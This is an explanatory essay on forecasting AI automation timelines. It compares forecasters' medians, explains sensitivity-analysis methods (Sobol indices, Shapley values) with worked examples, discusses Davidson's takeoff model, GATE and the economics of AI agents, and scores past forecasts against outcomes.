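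Ege Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Their forecasts are closer when compared as probabilities. According to Patel, Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20 per cent and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50 per cent, and the two agreed that this gap wasn't huge.

A median can exaggerate such a gap. Suppose for simplicity that an intelligence explosion leads to full automation almost immediately. A forecaster who gives an explosion a 51 per cent chance of happening before 2029 then has a median date for full automation before 2029. Another forecaster gives it a 20 per cent chance, and gives full automation a 4 per cent chance of arriving in each year after 2028 if it hasn't already. That forecaster's median is about 2040. A difference of about 30 percentage points in one assumption can therefore move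 the median by more than a decade.

Forecast dates depend heavily on whether AI research will speed itself up enough before something else holds it back. In the December version of the AI Futures model, with Eli Lifland's median inputs, improvements in research taste alone would make each doubling of research speed take 20 per cent longer than the last. If the first doubling took six months, five would take 3.7 years. In the earlier AI 2027 model, each doubling took about 30 per cent less time than the one before, so five would take 1.4 years from the same start. The doublings got faster in 38 per cent of the December simulations. More computing power and better coding can speed up research further, so this isn't the whole forecast, but much of it depends on a quantity that nobody can yet measure directly.

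Erdil and Kokotajlo may also be predicting dates for different events. If full automation includes physical jobs, it could come well after AI can do all intellectual work. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. That would be fast progress but still far short of automating every job.

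Some forecasters object to treating a system's arrival as the date when it takes over the work. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Lifland and colleagues forecast when AI will be able to automate white-collar work, so they and Narayanan could both be right. If a capable system arrived in 2027 and the analyst's firm took five years to reorganise, the analyst might still be employed in 2031. The delay would be much shorter if the system could do most of the reorganising itself, but none of the three models represents this possibility.

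## How can one tell which factor matters most?

To find out which inputs a model's forecast date depends on most, researchers use a sensitivity analysis, in which they change one or more inputs and measure how much the date changes. There are several ways to do this, and they can rank the same factors differently.

The saving from giving a task to AI is pW − a − v, where p is the success rate, W a person's pay for the task, a the inference cost and v the checking cost. Suppose W is $100 and a firm thinks that p lies between 0.4 and 0.9, v between $5 and $45, and a between $1 and $11.

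### Changing one input at a time

With all three inputs in the middle of their ranges, AI saves 65 − 6 − 25 = $34 per task. Raising only the success rate from 0.4 to 0.9 increases the saving by $50, from $9 to $59. Varying only the checking cost across its range changes the saving by $40, and varying only the inference cost changes it by $10. By this test, the success rate matters most and the inference cost matters least.

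Changing one input at a time is quick even for a large model, since 30 inputs need only 61 runs. Surprising results are also easy to trace to the input that changed. But the method tests each input only while the others stay at their middle values, so an input that matters a great deal when AI is unreliable, and hardly at all otherwise, could look unimportant.

### Dividing up the uncertainty

Changing all the inputs at once avoids this problem. A computer draws a random value for every input, works out the result and repeats this thousands of times. The usual measure of how much the results differ is their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. An input's first-order Sobol index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone found out that input's true value. For a result Y and an input Xᵢ, it is

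Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

where E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average result for a given value of Xᵢ.

The firm's example can be worked out by hand. If all values in an input's range are equally likely, its variance is the range's width squared, divided by 12. If the inputs are also independent, their variances add.

| Input | Swing in the saving | Variance | Share of the total | Share if a runs from $1 to $101 |
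|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | $50 | 208 | 60% | 18% |
| Checking cost | $40 | 133 | 38% | 11% |
| Inference cost | $10 | 8 | 2% | 71% |

The inference cost accounts for a tenth of the sum of the three swings but only 2 per cent of the variance, because variance depends on the square of the swing.

In the last column, the inference cost goes from least important to most important, although only the firm's beliefs about the price have changed, not AI itself. Someone who took Toby Ord's highest cost estimates at face value might believe the wide range, while someone who relied on METR's records of successful runs might believe the narrow one. AI loses money in about 3 per cent of cases with the narrow range and about 61 per cent with the wide one.

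This kind of ranking therefore reflects how uncertain someone is about each factor. If the firm ran twenty tasks and checked the bill, its range for the inference cost might shrink to a few dollars. The cost would then drop back to the bottom of the ranking, even though it was no lower than before.

### When spending more raises the success rate

So far, each input has affected the saving separately. In practice, a firm can often raise the success rate by paying for a longer run. Let q be the success rate when the firm spends $1 per task, and suppose that each further dollar removes one thirty-fifth of the failures that would otherwise happen:

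p = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − (a − 1)/35)

Let q range from 0.4 to 0.9, the checking cost from $5 to $45 as before, and spending from $1 to $29. The highest spending then removes 80 per cent of failures. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how bad the AI was to begin with:

| Success rate at $1 | Value of the failures removed by spending $28 more | Change in the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $48 | +$20 |
| 65% | $28 | 0 |
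| 90% | $8 | −$20 |

A firm that started from the middle of each range and changed one input at a time would conclude that spending makes no difference. Spending's first-order index is also zero, because its gains and losses average out. The initial success rate alone accounts for 34 per cent of the variance and the checking cost alone for 61 per cent. The remaining 5 per cent comes from the interaction between spending and the initial success rate.

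An input's total Sobol index includes all its interactions with other inputs. Here the totals are 39 per cent for the initial success rate, 61 per cent for checking and 5 per cent for spending. They add up to 105 per cent because an interaction between two inputs counts towards the totals of both.

Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the gains of cooperation, make the inputs' shares add up to 100 per cent again. One imagines learning the inputs one at a time, credits each with the additional variance it explains, and averages that credit over every possible order. The two inputs then each get half of the shared 5 per cent. This equal split is a reasonable convention, but no fact about the inputs makes it the right one.

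"Most important" can still have a clear meaning if one says what the ranking is for. A firm deciding what to measure first should use the first-order index, which shows how much uncertainty a measurement would remove. To decide which inputs it can safely ignore, the firm needs the total index, because an input with a first-order index of zero can still affect the result. Spending, for example, has a first-order index of zero but can change the saving by $20 in either direction.

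Variance is harder to divide among inputs when they are correlated. In Davidson's 10,000 simulations, fast growth in spending on one area of AI tends to come with fast growth in others, and high training requirements tend to come with a wide gap between partial and full automation, so knowing one of these values helps predict others. Shapley values can still divide the variance, but they may attribute some of it to an input that is merely correlated with one that matters.

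### Removing a limit

Another test is to remove one limit, or cap one resource, and recalculate the result. Earlier, capping what firms would pay hardly changed how fast affordable time horizons grew, which is good evidence that inference prices weren't driving that trend.

*Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of Davidson's study, tests how much AI's own contribution to progress matters by removing it. In the main scenario, AI takes 5.0 years to go from 20 to 100 per cent of cognitive tasks with that contribution and 14.0 years without it (the shorter summary gives 12). Across the five scenarios, removing it makes the transition between 1.7 and 4.5 times as long. The same factor can therefore have more than twice as large an effect under one set of assumptions as under another.

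The main driver of progress also changes as AI does more of the work. In a simple version of the model, once AI can do about a quarter of the research tasks, it adds more to the growth of research on software and chips than rising human investment does. For spending on chips, the threshold is about 45 per cent. *Takeoff speeds report* expects both thresholds to be somewhat higher when the remaining human tasks hold progress back. A ranking of the factors that is correct today could therefore be wrong by the time AI does half the work.

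Removing one limit at a time can also miss limits that act together. If AI can draft 30 reports a week and people can check 30, doubling either number alone still gives 30 checked reports a week, but doubling both gives 60.

The factor that causes the most uncertainty may not be the one that limits output. Suppose a firm's AI could draft 200 market reports a week, its staff can check exactly 30, and its clients would buy anywhere from 20 to 80, with each number equally likely. All the uncertainty about sales comes from client demand, so checking has a variance share of zero, yet checking limits sales in about five cases out of six. Being able to check ten more reports would add about 7.5 sales a week on average, while finding clients for ten more would add less than one and better drafting would add none.

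The factor most worth improving also depends on how much room there is to improve it and how much time and money that would take. In the saving formula, improving any input helps, whatever the values of the others. Raising the success rate by one percentage point is worth $1 per task, the same as cutting either cost by a dollar. But with every input at the middle of its narrow range, free inference would save only $6 per task, free checking $25 and a perfect success rate $35. A firm might still start with inference if it can install a cheaper model in five minutes. A firm with the wide range might find that the inference cost, its largest source of uncertainty, is only $3, so that reducing it would save very little.

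### Asking forecasters and comparing real cases

Some factors are hard to put into an equation, but a forecaster can still say how much they matter. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 per cent chance that AI will do most of market analysts' work by 2030. The forecast would rise to 60 per cent if checking became ten times cheaper within two years and fall to 30 per cent if it didn't. The forecaster thinks there is a one in three chance of such cheap checking. Finding out whether it happens would then remove about 8 per cent of the variance in the forecast:

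(⅓ × 0.2² + ⅔ × 0.1²) / (0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.08

A very unlikely factor adds little to the uncertainty, even if its effect would be dramatic. For example, a breakthrough that would raise the forecast to 95 per cent, but has only a 2 per cent chance of happening, would account for less than 3 per cent of the uncertainty.

These answers show what forecasters believe, and they don't cleanly separate causes. Checking might become easier because models had improved at everything, in which case the 60 per cent also includes the effect of better models. A narrower question would help, such as what would happen if today's models came with much better checking tools.

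Comparisons of real cases can test those beliefs. Ideally the cases differ in only one respect, but testing two changes together can reveal more. Suppose a firm has four similar teams and gives them different combinations of a new model and a tool that links every figure to its source. The numbers are invented:

| | Usable reports a month without links | Usable reports a month with links |
|---|---|---|
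| **Old model** | 10 | 12 |
| **New model** | 11 | 20 |

The two changes together double the firm's output, but neither does much alone, so a firm that tried only one would probably be disappointed. That matters more to a manager than how the gain is split. Averaged over the two possible orders of making the changes, the model accounts for 4.5 of the ten extra reports and the links for 5.5.

Real evidence rarely isolates one factor. METR's pilot with Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 comes close, because the task was the same and the model differed. Anthropic and its customers have nearly the same models, but their work, staff and rules all differ, so comparing them can't show how much each of these matters.

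### What decides the date in Davidson's model and GATE

Davidson changed one input at a time, moving each from a value that slows the transition to one that speeds it up. These seven had the largest effects on the time from 20 to 100 per cent of cognitive tasks, in order:

1. how much effective compute it takes to train AI for all cognitive tasks
2. how much less it takes to train AI for 20 per cent of them
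3. how much faster research goes when the effort doubles
4. how much software improves for a given amount of research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than other work
6. how strongly the tasks people still do hold research back
7. how far longer thinking can make up for less training

The top input also has a large effect on the date of full automation. When Davidson cut the median training requirement by a factor of 100,000 and reran the simulations, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034, and the median time from 20 to 100 per cent automation fell from 2.9 years to 1.7.

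Slow adoption and the cost of checking AI's work aren't on the list because the simulation has no inputs for them. Inference prices were also unlikely to rank high. *Takeoff speeds report* calculates that running the equivalent of a human brain would cost about $10 an hour, and assumes that AI will be cheaper than a person once it can do a task. Davidson also estimates that, by the time someone trains AI for every task, the world's chips could run about 10 trillion copies. So the ranking is evidence about what drives this model's results, but it doesn't show that checking or adoption matters less than training.

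The assumption about price has held up fairly well, since successful runs on METR's tasks seem to cost a few dollars per hour of human work. Leaving out checking is less well supported.

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which accompanies the simulations Epoch coded, calls the ranking a "superficial sensitivity analysis". One reason for caution is that the ranking applies only to the length of the transition. If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap lengthens the transition but makes full automation arrive sooner, because AI that can do 20 per cent of tasks arrives earlier and speeds up the rest.

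Changing one input can also change others without the user noticing. Davidson's model calculates the compute requirements for all tasks from the gap, in orders of magnitude, between the requirements for 20 and 100 per cent of tasks. It makes the gap between about 1 and 20 per cent half as wide. Suppose AI needs 10³² units of effective compute for 20 per cent of tasks and 10³⁶ for all of them. The easiest 1 per cent then needs 10³⁰. If a user raises the requirement for the hardest tasks to 10³⁸, the model lowers the requirement for the easiest tasks to 10²⁹. In the model, investment speeds up once AI can do 6 per cent of tasks, so a more pessimistic view of the hardest tasks can unintentionally bring the investment boom forward.

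Users also cannot tell from a ranking whether a whole range is wrong. The original interactive model assumed that effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, while a later update assumed about 12-fold. At a steady pace, crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes about ten years at the lower rate and less than four at the higher one.

*GATE* states that the speed of automation depends mainly on the same gap. This follows almost directly from its equation, in which doubling the gap, measured in powers of ten, halves the share of tasks that each tenfold increase in effective compute automates. Because the result comes from how the model is built, it isn't evidence that the gap matters more than checking or adoption in the real economy.

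Testing GATE one input at a time raises two practical problems. Its developers set the starting share of tasks done by AI so that, with the other inputs at their default values, the model matches actual spending on computing. If a user changes only how easily tasks can replace one another, the model may no longer match today's economy. The program that solves the equations can also fail for some inputs, so Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and see whether it disappears.

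*GATE* says one could test the model's settings across plausible ranges, but that this can't make up for what the model leaves out. No choice of settings would show how much its reviewers' objections matter, such as the economist Golub's objection about changes in how people and AI work together, or Greenblatt's about superhuman AI.

### Reliability, checking and the price of inference

In rough estimates from February 2026 of the economics of AI agents, reliability matters most, followed by checking, and the price of inference matters least.

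The estimates assume that a firm gives an agent a whole task, has a person review the result and starts again from scratch after each failure. For a task that would take a person t hours, the average cost of a success is

t × (c + rw) / S(t)

where c is the inference cost per hour of human work, r is the length of a review as a share of t, w is the reviewer's hourly pay and S(t) is the chance of success. In the main case, an agent takes 80 steps per hour of human work at 22 cents each, so c is $17.60. A review takes 20 per cent as long as the task, and people cost $150 an hour. The chance of success follows the curve with a falling failure rate described earlier, with k = 0.7.

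The estimates assumed a 50 per cent horizon of 5 hours. At that horizon, an agent would need almost 20 attempts on average to complete a 40-hour task, and the total cost would be about $37,200, compared with $6,000 for a person. The table shows how much three improvements would cut the agent's cost at that horizon and at one of 40 hours, which the best models have since reached on METR's tasks.

| | 40-hour task, 5-hour horizon | 40-hour task, 40-hour horizon | 8-hour task, 40-hour horizon |
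|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost per success** | $37,200 | $3,800 | $480 |
| **Horizon doubles** | −68% | −23% | −8% |
| **Review time halves** | −32% | −32% | −32% |
| **Inference price halves** | −18% | −18% | −18% |

Reliability ranks first only in the left-hand column, where the task is eight times as long as the horizon. The price and the review time multiply the cost, while the horizon affects an exponent, so reliability has an enormous effect on tasks much longer than the horizon and a small effect on tasks much shorter than it. The original ranking therefore depends partly on which tasks were chosen. For work with much shorter horizons, such as using a computer by sight, the left-hand column may still be the better guide.

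Assuming that the firm repeats the whole task also makes reliability seem more important. A firm would normally stop a run that was going badly, keep the good parts of a failed one, or divide the work. In an earlier version of the same estimates, dividing a 24-hour task reduced its cost from more than four times a person's to between one and two times. Cotra suggests that many projects lasting months are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks. If so, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on much larger projects, and the limit would become how well someone could divide and coordinate the work. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since people on a long project also benefit from understanding the whole.

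The ranking of checking above price is more robust. On the estimates' figures, reviews cost more than inference whenever they take more than 12 per cent of the time a person would need to do the task. If inference costs $3.60 per hour of human work, as METR's successful runs suggest, the threshold falls to 2.4 per cent. In the market research analyst's example, checking linked figures took 17 per cent of the original time. Price would matter more than checking for work that a program can check almost for free, and for tasks where the model runs at very expensive settings.

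The factor that ranked first also changed fastest. The estimates assumed that horizons would double every seven months, and gave AI even odds of completing a month-long task in January 2029. If a 40-hour horizon doubled every 3.6 months instead, it would reach a month of work after two more doublings, in mid-2027.

### What past forecasts got wrong

Old forecasts provide a different kind of evidence because they can be checked against what happened. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores 18 months of forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in predicting world events), along with Todd's own forecasts. Almost everyone except company leaders had expected slower progress than occurred.

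| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
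| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

The errors are easier to compare when measured in time. Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97 per cent in 2030, so the actual result came more than three years early. The time horizon was about eight months early, and revenue was at least five months early. The largest error concerned famous open problems. In December 2024, the median answer from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

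These results suggest that forecasters misjudged reasoning on checkable problems more than anything else in the table. Todd had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new insights. That gap turned out to be small in mathematics, but it may not be small in work where nobody can check the answer.

Todd gives two other reasons for the errors. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about fivefold in 16 months, while one that doubles every four months grows sixteenfold. A forecast of ninefold growth is too high if the slow trend holds and too low if the fast one does. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark can take as much progress as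 going from 10 to 20 per cent.

The forecasts about mathematics, programming and time horizons may therefore all have missed because the fast trend continued. If so, they are weaker evidence about forecasters' judgement than three independent errors would be.

Other groups predicted the pace of AI progress in 2025 more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey in which the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, almost exactly right. The forecasts were also close on most of the other benchmarks, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills.

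Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a 50 per cent horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March this seemed far too cautious, and Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours. In November the horizon was about a working week. METR had changed its tasks by then, but the original range now looks more accurate than the revised guess.

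A forecast can overestimate one factor and underestimate another. According to Todd, progress has been 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid development. But the scenario underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effects on GDP (last row of the table), even though they expected weaker systems than arrived. This is weak evidence that they overestimated how easily capable AI would change the economy, because the GDP forecast was easy to get right. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $100 billion is about 0.1 per cent of world output. Even if every dollar that customers spent had produced five dollars of extra output, the gain would have been only about half a per cent.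 None of the forecasts in the table concerns the effort of checking AI's work or the time firms need to reorganise, so the scores can't show whether people misjudged those.
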